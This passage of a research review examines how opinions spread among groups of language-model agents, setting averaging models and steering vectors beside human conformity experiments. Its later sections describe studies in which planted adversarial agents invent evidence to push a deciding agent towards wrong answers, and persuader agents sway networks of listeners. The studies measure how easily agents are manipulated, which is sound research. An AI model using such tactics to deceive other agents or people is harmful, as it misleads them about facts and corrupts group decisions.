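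Other tests of the rule give different results, partly because they measure different things. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that groups of five largely followed Friedkin-Johnsen, except for groups of Mistral Large, and that the agents were over 80% open to influence on average. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) examines the groups' final opinions. Its agents reached consensus, but DeGroot's rule correctly predicted whether that consensus would be for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement in a group is therefore poor evidence that its members averaged their opinions.

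### The pull of the model's own view

Because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions under either rule. Pokharel and Dantu found that language models' opinions sometimes do leave that range. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value. The probability of the correct answer left the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B runs and 27% of gpt-oss-20b runs. Some of these cases may be noise, since the measure takes the largest overshoot by any agent in any round.

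To explain changes in opinion, Pokharel and Dantu's model includes a hidden anchor for each agent, an opinion that keeps pulling on the agent and may differ from its starting opinion. Adding the anchor raised the share of changes the model explained in new Llama runs from about 5% to 44%. It did not help for Qwen and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and did not look for it in the activations.

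*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull in groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. The researchers assigned each agent a starting opinion and scored its later posts by their similarity to reference texts for and against. When the model of opinion change included a pull towards one opinion shared by all agents, its error in predicting the group mean fell by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agents of it. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shared pull could come from the scoring method.

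This seems to contradict the good fit in Abedini and colleagues' groups, where a pull towards the starting opinion was enough. But the agents in those groups formed their own first opinions, while Probine and colleagues assigned opinions to their agents. Perhaps models return to the opinion they would have given anyway, which looks like attachment to the starting opinion only when they chose it themselves. The Llama-3.1-70B runs don't fit this explanation neatly, because those agents also chose their first answers and still moved well past them.

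The shared pull also weakens a fixed agent's influence. The weights that Probine and colleagues fitted imply a value for ψ, the weight on neighbours divided by all the weight that does not go to an agent's own last opinion. On gun control, ψ is 0.01 for Llama 3.1 and 0.49 for Gemma 3. In the fully connected group of six, Gemma peers would therefore move 16% of the way towards a fixed agent, and Llama peers about 0.25%. ψ also changes with the topic, and for Gemma it falls to 0.04 on vaccines. An experimenter who finds no peer shift with one model and one question therefore learns little about other combinations.

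### Measuring the pull before the experiment

Showing a model one neighbour's opinion and measuring how far its answer moves may not isolate ψ, because other information can move the answer too. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, ran this test on five leading models of mid-2026. When the neighbour's number changed, the models' answers moved by between 15% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 43% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of the change. In the two models where Yang compared them, an impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so this pull is not specifically social.

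How far a model moved in response to one neighbour also predicted group behaviour poorly. In written discussions among six agents, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, although these models had moved least in response to one neighbour, while the DeepSeek groups stayed divided. Yang got better predictions by measuring how far a model moved after reading written arguments from a whole group. Across 16 models, this group pull correlated at −0.70 with how far apart the agents' opinions were at the end. An estimate of ψ should therefore come from the kind of conversation the experiment will use.

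Yang also gives a test for whether agents are averaging their opinions or moving toward the model's own view. The experimenter starts unsteered groups at different average opinions and compares where they finish. If the final mean follows the starting mean, the agents are averaging, but if every group finishes in the same place, the model's own view decides the outcome. On remote work, the final mean of groups of four different models stayed within about one point of the starting mean on a scale of 100. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points lower than they began. A fixed agent is much more likely to shift a group's opinion on questions like remote work.

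Yang found, as Probine and colleagues did, that the models that changed their opinions at all gave almost no weight to their first opinion. These models stayed close to their latest opinion, which slows persuasion but, under DeGroot's rule, does not prevent it.

### Does the network matter?

The formulas take the attention weight w as given, but it may depend on the agents' beliefs and messages. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) keeps the Friedkin-Johnsen weighted mix of starting beliefs, but presents evidence that the weights depend on those beliefs. A fixed agent's influence could then change with the opinion it holds, even if the network stays the same.

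Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, rejects averaging altogether. He gave eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) a prior probability and a peer's probability for a claim, then read each model's new probability from its token probabilities. In exchanges with a clear disagreement, 5–24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer. Averaging with non-negative weights cannot produce such a move. The wording of the peer's message also changed its effect.

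Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Network connectivity explained almost nothing about their final mean opinion. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the network altered the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model altered it by up to 0.82.

Abedini and colleagues, by contrast, found that moving the planted agent from a leaf to the hub nearly tripled its success. Both results can be right, because Dhayalkar's real groups had no planted agent. Those groups show that the network has little effect on where a group drifts by itself, but the network can still strongly affect which single agent everyone reads.

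Dhayalkar's simulations are harder to reconcile with the theory. Fixing up to 10% of the agents at 0.95 moved the final mean by at most 0.15. If every other agent averaged its opinion with that of one random neighbour per round, a population starting at 0.5 would move by about 0.35 over the same 30 rounds. In most of the models, the fixed agents mainly stopped the others from agreeing. But these simulations build whole populations out of exchanges with one peer at a time, and that kind of measurement misled Yang about groups.

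### Messages distort opinions

The rules also assume that agents read each other's opinions exactly, but language models read each other's text. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) separated opinion from text by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned the number into a short comment, a second call to the same model turned the comment back into a number, and a formula updated the listeners' beliefs. The topic was transport policy in a fictional town, on which no model should have a strong view.

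With stubborn agents in the group, the final beliefs matched the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction closely, with an R² of 0.93–0.99. This does not show that language models follow the rule by themselves, since Akbar and colleagues built it into the update. It does show that the rule can survive translation into language and back. (Being linear, it also rules out any sudden tipping point as a committed minority grows, and none appeared.)

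Without stubborn agents, small errors in translation added up. Groups with a mean starting belief of 0.50 should have stayed there. GPT-5.4 groups did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups ended at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout groups at 0.01. Claude's errors were mostly in one direction. For example, a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24. GPT-5.4 exaggerated in both directions, so its errors cancelled out.

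The Friedkin-Johnsen rule explains why stubbornness helps. If every message makes its writer's opinion sound lower by an amount δ, a group of identical agents settles below its mean prior by

$$\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}\,\delta$$

At ψ = 0.6 this is 1.5δ, and it keeps growing as ψ approaches 1, limited only by the ends of the opinion scale. The peers most open to a fixed agent are therefore also the most affected by misreadings, and a steering vector could cause misreadings by changing the agent's tone. Peers respond to the position they read in a message, which may be more or less extreme than the steered agent's answer to a private belief question.

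### Why a steered agent may not be fixed

Steering does not stop an agent from giving way to its peers, and how much this weakens its influence depends on what steering changes.

In the same fully connected group of six, with ψ = 0.6 for every agent that can move, the peers' mean still moves by 0.23 for each unit the steered agent moves. If steering only raises the agent's prior by 1, the agent's final opinion rises by a, where a = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.23a, so a = 0.46. If steering instead adds 1 to every opinion the agent would otherwise have expressed, then a = 1 + 0.6 × 0.23a, so a = 1.16.

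| What steering does | Movement of the steered agent | Average movement per peer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it one unit higher | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Raises its prior by one unit | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Adds one unit to every opinion it expresses | 1.16 | 0.27 |

An agent with a raised prior has less than half the influence of a fixed agent, because its peers pull it back. An agent with a constant push has slightly more influence than a fixed agent. Its peers move towards it, their replies raise the opinion it would express without the push, and the push is added to that.

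The earlier finding that steering and evidence both add to a model's log-odds supports treating steering as a constant push, at least at moderate strength. It also implies that a strongly steered agent would look almost fixed. In the toy example, the objections that reversed the agent's likely answer at k = 0.5 would lower the probability of "yes" only from 99% to 95% at k = 2. However, very strong steering can produce incoherent text, which peers may give less weight.

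Some traits would change the agent's openness rather than its opinion. A sycophancy vector, for example, could raise the steered agent's ψ and make it follow its peers. Before running any group, the experimenter can check for this by switching the vector on, showing the agent peer messages for and against its position, and measuring how far its answer moves. The formulas for a fixed agent apply if the answer hardly moves. If it moves as far as an unsteered copy's would, they do not apply, and the experimenter should fit the steered agent's ψ along with its peers'.

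## Experiments with planted participants, from people to language models

Psychologists have long studied influence by planting a confederate in a group, someone who poses as an ordinary participant but follows the experimenter's instructions. These experiments test factors that the averaging rules leave out, such as whether a speaker is alone in holding a view or sometimes wavers. Researchers have since repeated some of these experiments with a language model in place of the unsuspecting participant.

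### One person against a planted majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, had groups of seven to nine male students take turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. In each group, only one student was a real participant. The rest were confederates, who all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, adds that the real participant spoke second to last. The 123 participants who faced the confederates gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for 37 people who judged the lines without hearing anyone else. About a quarter of the 123 never gave in, and about as many gave in on at least eight of the 12 trials.

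Later experiments found a somewhat smaller effect. *The power of social influence* (2023) cites a review of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was 25%.

A steered agent has no allies, however, and a lone opponent had almost no effect on Asch's participants. They answered wrongly 3.6% of the time when one confederate contradicted them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. The rate stayed between 31% and 37% with larger groups of up to fifteen. One steered agent will probably not convince many peers when the answer to a question is obvious.

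A steered agent could still change its peers' answers by breaking up an agreement. When one of Asch's confederates gave the correct answer, participants made only a quarter as many errors. A confederate who was even more wrong than the majority also cut errors, to 9%. The remaining errors were all moderate, so this dissenter freed people from the majority without winning anyone over to their own answer. A steered agent might do the same in a group that would otherwise agree. Its peers' answers could then shift a lot, but in ways that have little to do with the direction of the steering, so the experimenter should record which answer each peer moves to.

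Asch also tested the effect of losing an ally. A confederate answered correctly for six trials, and with this support 18 of 27 participants made no errors. Then the confederate joined the majority, and the participants began giving in about as often as people who had never had an ally. When the confederate instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

This complicates experiments that set k to 0 midway through a conversation. If the formerly steered agent then sides with the rest of the group, agents that had agreed with it may drop its earlier view because their ally switched sides. The experimenter can check for this by removing the agent from the conversation instead, in both the steered and the unsteered run.

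### A minority that never wavers

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) planted a minority of two confederates in groups with four real participants. Each group judged the colour of 36 blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, 8.42% of the real participants' answers were also green. When the confederates said green 24 times and blue 12 times, this fell to 1.25%.

If influence depended only on how often people heard "green", the wavering confederates should have had two-thirds of the effect, or about 5.6%. The averaging rules predict roughly this because they are linear. The much larger drop suggests that consistency matters in itself.

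A moderately steered agent may waver in much the same way. In the earlier worked example, the agent says "yes" 62% of the time at k = 0.5, close to the inconsistent confederates' rate of two-thirds. Its average position could look extreme enough for the experiment even while its messages contradict each other. Experimenters should therefore check how often the steered agent keeps the same position from one message to the next.

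After the group session, the participants took a colour test alone, which the experimenters presented as a separate study. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, report that people who had heard the consistent minority called some disks green that others would usually see as closer to blue. The shift was larger among those who had not said "green" in the group. Moscovici and Personnaz suggest that people avoid siding openly with a minority, but its persistence makes them look at the slide again. When a majority disagrees with them, people instead think about why their answer differs and pay less attention to the slide.

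Deutsch and Gerard (1955) had already distinguished two reasons for following others: informational influence, which is taking other people's answers as evidence, and normative influence, which is conforming to their expectations. They predicted that normative influence would weaken when people believed that nobody could identify their answers. A majority should therefore get more agreement in public than in private, whereas Moscovici expected the reverse for a minority.

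The evidence for private change is weak, and Moscovici himself came to doubt the colour test, since participants might just have picked up the word "green". He and Personnaz tried to avoid this problem by testing afterimages. After looking at a blue slide, people see yellow-orange on a white screen, and after a green one they see red-purple. Each of 46 women took part with one other person, who in two of the three conditions publicly called the blue slide green. The experimenters told some participants that 82% of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and others that only 18% had.

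Participants who believed the confederate was in the minority reported afterimages that moved towards red-purple, especially after she had left the room. But Moscovici and Personnaz standardised the scores separately for each phase, so the scores show only where the groups stood relative to each other. The minority group of 18 people also happened to start lowest, and some of its rise may be a return to the average. Moscovici and Personnaz considered the effect suggestive and not firmly established.

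Still, a steering experiment can easily test for both kinds of change by comparing the peers' messages with their private answers to belief questions. Asking the peers whether the steered agent influenced them would be less useful. The people who gave in to Asch's majority all underestimated how often they had, and none of the women in the afterimage experiment admitted to any influence.

### How groups treat a deviant

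Refusing to waver can also turn a group against the speaker. In 1951 Stanley Schachter planted three people in club discussions about how to treat a juvenile delinquent. One held an extreme position throughout, one started there but came round to the group's view, and one agreed with the group from the beginning. The members argued with the participant who held out and then tended to reject him when they voted on whom to keep in the group, but they accepted the one who had come round.

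Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. According to the replication record in FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, they found the same rejection in the vote, but weaker. The pattern of who talked to whom was in the same direction as in 1951, but unlike Schachter's participants, members did not give the deviant worse committee jobs.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, rejection would lower the attention weight w that peers give to the steered agent. A formula with a fixed w would then overestimate the agent's influence late in a long conversation. The experimenter can detect this by counting the messages peers address to the steered agent in each round, and by asking them at the end which member they would remove. But a language model can't ignore someone quite as a person can, because the steered agent's messages still enter its context even if it stops replying,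 unless the system filters them out.

### A norm that outlives its founders

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether confederates' influence on a group lasts after they leave. Members of a small group publicly estimated the size of a visual illusion. At first most of them were confederates who gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one by one with new participants, and later replaced those participants too. The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate had left, but it shrank with each one until the estimates returned to normal.

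The Friedkin-Johnsen rule can produce this pattern. Suppose each new generation takes 60% of its estimate from the previous one and 40% from what it sees for itself. The first generation without confederates would keep 60% of the exaggeration, the third 22% and the fifth 8%. Jacobs and Campbell did not replace the whole group at once, so this is a simplification, but it shows how a norm can outlast its founders without becoming permanent.

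Caldwell and Millen (2008) used the same replacement method to study whether groups can pass on improvements at a task. Replacement is even easier with language models, since a fresh copy with an empty context can replace any agent. Replacing only the steered agent would test whether its original peers keep the view it spread. If those peers were then replaced as well, the experiment would test whether the view persists among agents that have never read a steered message.

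### Language models among scripted peers

The conformity tests on language models mostly follow Asch. The experimenter writes the other participants' answers in advance, puts them in the prompt and asks the model for its own answer last, so only one language model takes part.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, placing each model in a group with six scripted peers. In one version, the peers gave a wrong answer straight away. In another, the model first saw several rounds in which the peers were right, and then they gave a wrong answer to the current question. A third version reversed this, with peers who had been wrong in the earlier rounds and were now right. The table shows how often the largest model of each series answered wrongly in the group, among questions it had answered correctly alone.

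| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The average without history, 23.5%, is close to the 25% in the replications of Asch. But the two numbers measure different things, because these questions are hard and some of the models' errors may not be due to the peers.

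The last column looks very different from Asch's results. When peers with a bad record gave the correct answer, the models got the question wrong 47% of the time on average, even though they had been right on their own. Asch's majority gave correct answers on six trials, four of them after it had been wrong, and his participants made only three errors in 738 judgments on those six trials. Part of the gap may be because people could easily see that the majority was right about the lines, while the models could not check a reasoning problem at a glance. Still, the models' errors suggest that a steered agent with a history of bad answers could push its peers away from whatever it says next, even when it is right.

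The effect was stronger when the peers had answered correctly in more earlier rounds. Llama 3 70B followed the peers to a wrong answer on 33.9% of questions after one such round and on 44.4% after five. Asch found no clear increase over a session, as his participants made nearly as many errors in the first half as in the second. However, his majority was wrong on six of the nine trials in each half, so its record did not improve as the session went on.

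In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with one to nine scripted peers. Among the factual questions, they used only those that the model answered correctly alone. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply when the peers all gave the same wrong answer but hardly fell when each gave a wrong answer picked at random, so agreement among the peers mattered more than their number. As with Asch's participants, one dissenter reduced conformity even if the dissenter was also wrong, though the effect was small in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with.

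All four models also conformed more when the peers sounded confident. Hesitant phrasing lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. A steering vector that changes how certain an agent sounds could therefore increase its influence on some models and decrease it on others.

Results for the same model can differ widely between tests. Qwen2 7B was one of two models that resisted the majority in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but Weng and colleagues found that six peers giving wrong answers made it fail 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The tests used different questions and prompts, and I'd guess both contributed. A conformity score from one test is weak evidence of how the same model will behave as a peer in another.

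### Uncertainty, audience and source

Zhu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to conform on questions where it had been less confident in its original answer. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subject areas where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subject areas. People also rely more on others when a task is hard.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, question whether low confidence causes conformity. They gave 12 models with 3 to 34 billion parameters visual tasks like Asch's, in which the models compared lines, colours or numbers of dots. They used only images that a model identified correctly when nobody else had answered. Harder comparisons led to much more conformity, but among images of the same difficulty, a model's confidence made no consistent difference. This may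 be compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding, because their questions also differed in difficulty and the less confident answers may have been answers to harder questions. Bellina and colleagues' selection of images also left out every case in which the model was really unsure.

Their experiments test Social Impact Theory, which Bibb Latané developed to describe influence on people. According to the theory, influence depends on how many others there are, how much authority they have and how close they are. All three mattered for the models:

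- Most models conformed more with every added peer, up to the maximum of ten, and some ended up giving the wrong answer almost every time. Only a few large ones levelled off after three or four, as people do.
- The models conformed more when the prompt attributed the answers to scientists, judges or policemen, and less when it attributed them to children or chatbots.
- Telling a model that the others belonged to its own group raised conformity by up to 60%, even if the group was just an arbitrary letter. Describing them as far away or their answers as old lowered it by up to about 30%.

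So a steered agent may have less influence if the prompt describes it to its peers as an AI, and more if the prompt describes all the agents as one team.

Breaking the group's unanimity reduced conformity, much as it did in Asch's experiments. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the scripted answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were. Most models also conformed more when told in the prompt that other participants would see their answer. This matches what Deutsch and Gerard predicted for people, although the models' audience existed only in the prompt. In a steering experiment, the wording of the private belief question can therefore affect the answers.

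These tests are less informative about Moscovici's question because they mainly put one model in front of a majority, whereas a steering experiment has one altered agent and several unaltered ones. The models are also old by now, and the peers cannot reply to an objection. Experiments with a planted agent in a live debate, such as those of Abedini and colleagues, are closer to a steering experiment.

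### Acting a role and being steered

A confederate knowingly plays a role. Asch explained the experiment to his confederates, rehearsed it once, and told them to speak clearly and firmly but not to argue with the participant. The first to speak had the answers on a small card. Sherif (1937), in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, paired one confederate with one unsuspecting participant in each of seven groups and assigned the confederate a range of estimates, such as 1 to 3 inches. He used the same confederate in every group to keep the source of influence constant.

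A prompted agent is the closest counterpart to a planted participant, since it has instructions and can follow them well or badly. A steered agent has no role and works out its answer from the same question and messages as everyone else. Asch's confederates still saw which line was correct while they named another, but steering can change the agent's private answer along with its public one.

Steering an agent gives the experimenter less control than using a confederate. Confederates give exactly the answers the experimenter chose, whereas a steered agent may state its view weakly, argue it badly or give it up after an objection. Two runs with the same vector can therefore expose the peers to different messages, and a small shift among the peers may mean either that they resisted the steered agent's influence or that its messages were weak.

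Mori and Arai ran a human experiment with a similar structure. They gave participants polarised sunglasses that made them see different lines on the same screen, so nobody had to pretend. *The power of social influence* reports that 16 Japanese women conformed about as much as people do with confederates, but 10 men did not conform at all. The groups are too small to show whether the lack of confederates affected the men's result.

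## How one planted agent changes the beliefs of others

In most of the conformity tests so far, the experimenter wrote the other participants' messages in advance. Using a planted agent is closer to a steering experiment, because a prompt fixes the position the agent must defend but the agent writes its own arguments. How much influence it appears to have depends partly on how researchers measure it. Some record only the final answer of the agent being pressured, while others also ask that agent about its beliefs in separate questions that never enter the conversation.

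### One voice among five

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding agent a multiple-choice question and five advisers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. They instructed between zero and five of the advisers to defend the same wrong option and allowed them to invent evidence for it. The other advisers tried to answer correctly. Because there were always five advisers, adding the first adversary meant replacing an honest adviser, much as a steering experiment replaces an unsteered copy with the steered agent.

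The models were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024, and Gemma 3 12B from March 2025. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about gender stereotypes where the text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

| Adversaries among the five advisers | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o |
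|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 97.9% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 91.4% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Across eight categories of social-bias and knowledge questions, one adversary lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model except Qwen2.5 7B, which lost up to 5. In most models, accuracy fell steeply only once the adversaries were in the majority. The same happened when o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, made the decision. On similar questions about race, it was right 98.8% of the time with one adversary, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

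Ko and colleagues measured only the final answer, which can hide a gradual change in belief. Suppose each adversary adds 20 percentage points to the deciding agent's probability for the wrong option, roughly as an averaging rule would predict. If the agent always picks the likelier of two options, its answer will not change until the third adversary is added, even though the first shifted its belief by the same amount. The experimenter would have to record the probabilities of the options as well as the answer to find out whether one planted agent shifts beliefs in this set-up.

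The prompt also told the deciding agent to combine its advisers' responses into a single conclusion. Siding with three advisers out of five is a reasonable way to follow that instruction, so the collapse is not clear evidence of social pressure. Peers in a steering experiment should not get this instruction.

An adversary's prompt can specify the exact option to defend, which a steering vector for a general trait cannot do. But a trait could produce some of the same wrong answers. In one example, a witness reports that a man threw a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him. Three adversaries argue that nobody can determine who started the fight, and the deciding agent agrees, citing the majority. An agent steered towards excessive caution might give that answer without any instruction to mislead.

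### What makes a lone voice persuasive

A single adversary had more influence when its model was stronger than the deciding agent's. When Ko and colleagues replaced a Qwen2.5 7B adversary with the 14B version, a 7B deciding agent's accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 73.8% to 67.6%. A 14B deciding agent's accuracy stayed at about 69% whichever of six models played the adversary. The deciding agents did not know which model had written a message, so they could only have reacted to the text.

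*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same factor in more than 2,500 debates on five topics, including universal basic income and the death penalty. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o moderator judged which debater was most persuasive. The debaters came from four pairs of larger and smaller models: GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and two pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

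One larger model facing two smaller ones won 66% of turns when it argued for the proposal and 58% when it argued against it. The average, which largely cancels out the moderator's leanings, is 62%. The larger model won 67% of turns against a single smaller opponent, so being outnumbered lowered its win rate by only about 5 points. Choi and colleagues did not test a larger model against more than two smaller ones.

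They also conclude that the moderator sided with majorities, but the evidence for this is weaker. When all three debaters ran on the same model, the pair won 62–65% of turns. A moderator that picked a debater at random would side with the pair 67% of the time. It would side with the lone larger model only 33% of the time.

The moderator stated which debater it thought had argued best, but Choi and colleagues did not separately ask what the moderator believed about the topic. An agent can find an argument persuasive and keep its own view. The debaters could also change their positions. Under their prompt, their values "must never waver", but they could end the debate by declaring complete agreement, and some of the smaller or outnumbered debaters did. In a debate on immigration, the smaller model gave up its assigned side after two exchanges.

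The larger models probably won because they argued better. If an experimenter used a steering vector instead of instructions to strengthen one debater's conviction, any resulting loss of reasoning ability could therefore cancel out the effect of the stronger conviction.

The length of an adversary's messages also matters, at least for some questions. Ko and colleagues had one adversary write between one sentence and three paragraphs. On questions about gender where the text contained the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% as the adversary's average message grew from 53 to 254 words. Accuracy stayed at 99% on the ambiguous questions and fell by less than 2 points on the knowledge questions.

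Rhetoric had less consistent effects. The researchers told three adversaries to stress their credentials, their logic or the emotions at stake. None of these styles increased the adversaries' influence on Qwen2.5 7B. With the 14B model, appeals to credentials and logic lowered accuracy on knowledge questions, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on ambiguous questions about stereotypes. This comparison may understate the effect of rhetoric, because the ordinary adversary prompts already asked for persuasive arguments and some asked for authoritative ones.

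A steering vector could change the length or tone of messages by accident. If a vector for optimism also makes an agent write three times as much, its peers may be reacting to the extra text. Experimenters can compare message lengths in the steered and unsteered runs, or set the same word limit in both.

### Disagreement without a change of mind

An agent can also argue with a planted opponent without changing its own position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied this with three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. They debated in pairs on 50 political and social survey questions with no correct answer. With each message, an agent also reported how much it agreed with the other agent's last message and which survey answer it currently chose. The other agent saw only the message.

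In one test, Qian resumed saved debates and privately told one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent replied once, and then the debate stopped. Qian compared 300 of these cases with the original debates, which had continued from the same points without the instruction.

| | Original debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient strongly agrees with the challenger | 50.0% | 6.3% |
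| Recipient leans towards disagreeing | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changes its chosen answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The instruction changed what the recipients said about the challenger's message far more than it changed their answers. The difference in the last row is about four cases out of 300, which could easily be due to chance, although a true effect of a few percentage points is also possible.

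The chosen answers are stated positions, but Qian also measured belief in the two open-weight models. Each model rated its own earlier statement in separate requests outside the debate, and Qian averaged the seven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Qwen's average was 6.76 out of 7 when neutral filler text replaced the challenger's message, 6.26 with the original message, and 5.54 with the forced disagreement. Inkling's average fell only slightly across the same three conditions, from 6.99 to 6.89 to 6.79.

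The probability of the recipient's existing answer also changed. In Qwen, it rose by 4.8 percentage points in the original debates and fell by 2.5 points after forced disagreement. In Inkling, the corresponding changes were a rise of 0.9 points and a fall of 3.9. The challenger therefore seems to have weakened the recipients' positions a little, usually without changing their answers. A steering experiment that recorded only answers could miss a shift of this size in a peer.

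The test probably understates what a planted agent can do, because the challenger had only one message to make its case. The challenger may also have contradicted itself. In the original debates, the same agent strongly agreed with the message in 52% of cases, so the instruction often reversed what it would have said. An agent steered from the start could argue for one position throughout, and the experiments on human minorities suggest that this consistency matters.

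The closest steering equivalent would be subtracting a sycophancy vector from the challenger's activations, which might make it more willing to disagree without telling it what to oppose. An experimenter could do this with Qwen3.8-27B or Inkling because their parameters are public. The experimenter would first need to check that subtracting the vector produces real objections, since an agent that flatters less may still agree.

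Qian's probabilities also suggest that peers may be much harder to move once they have committed to an answer. In the debate, the option Qwen went on to choose had a probability of 46% before Qwen had given any answer, and 93% once its own answer was in the context. In Inkling the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Part of the rise may come from the reasoning behind the answer, because the models reasoned before answering in the debate but not in the separate requests. The experimenter should still keep a peer's initial answer to the belief question out of both its own context and the conversation.

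### One persuader and two rivals

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and Salesforce, studies whole networks of agents instead of pairs. The agents post, comment, repost, like and follow each other on a simulated social network for ten rounds. There are five networks of 18 to 42 members, with links copied from real Twitter networks. In every run, one agent tries to persuade the others, the listeners, of a policy statement. In half of the runs, a second persuader argues against it.

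The 55 statements cover topics such as carbon taxes, gun control and compulsory voting. All the agents in a run used the same model, which was GPT-4o (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). The researchers ran every combination of network, statement, model and number of persuaders twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

After each round, every listener privately answers a question with seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If p<sub>j</sub> is the probability the model gives to option j, its belief score is

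$$b = \sum_{j=1}^{7} p_j\,\frac{j-1}{6}$$

A listener split evenly between "neutral" (0.50) and "lean to agree" (0.67) scores about 0.58. The score measures belief separately from what the listener posts. But the listener's context still contains its feed, including any posts by the persuaders, so the score does not show whether the belief would last without those posts.

With one persuader, 53% of GPT-4o listeners ended up in favour of the statement after their belief in it rose by at least 0.10. Adding a rival raised the share that ended up against it from 4.5% to 25.5%. It also made beliefs less stable, as 58% of listeners started neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times as many as with one persuader. The other models showed the same pattern. Average beliefs on each topic moved away from the model's own view with one persuader, but ended close to it with two. Two opposing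 persuaders may roughly cancel out, so that the outcome depends on the model's own view.

The study has no runs without a persuader, so it cannot show how much of the change in beliefs would have happened anyway. The starting beliefs are another problem. The researchers assigned each listener a starting belief from 0.1 to 0.9, based on how close it was to the persuader in the network. But they told a listener assigned 0.1 in its prompt that it had no strong opinion yet, which the belief question would score near 0.5. If the reported changes are measured from the assigned numbers, such a listener would seem to have moved a long way before reading anything.

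In a small additional test, the researchers reversed the statement but kept the network and roles the same. The average change in belief switched direction in three of the four combinations of model and number of persuaders. The network alone therefore cannot explain the direction, but the test does not separate the persuader's influence from the model's own view of the statement.

### The effect of a dense network

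One of the five networks is much denser than the others, with 65% of all possible links compared with 10–26%. The table shows the share of listeners whose belief rose by at least 0.10, as a range across the four models.

| | Dense network | Four sparser networks |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Two rival persuaders | 49–68% | 37–55% |

The researchers suggest that in a dense network, other agents' posts drown out a lone persuader, but when there are two persuaders, the density strengthens whichever side takes the lead. The effect on a lone persuader fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which an agent with a fixed opinion loses influence as its peers pay more attention to each other.

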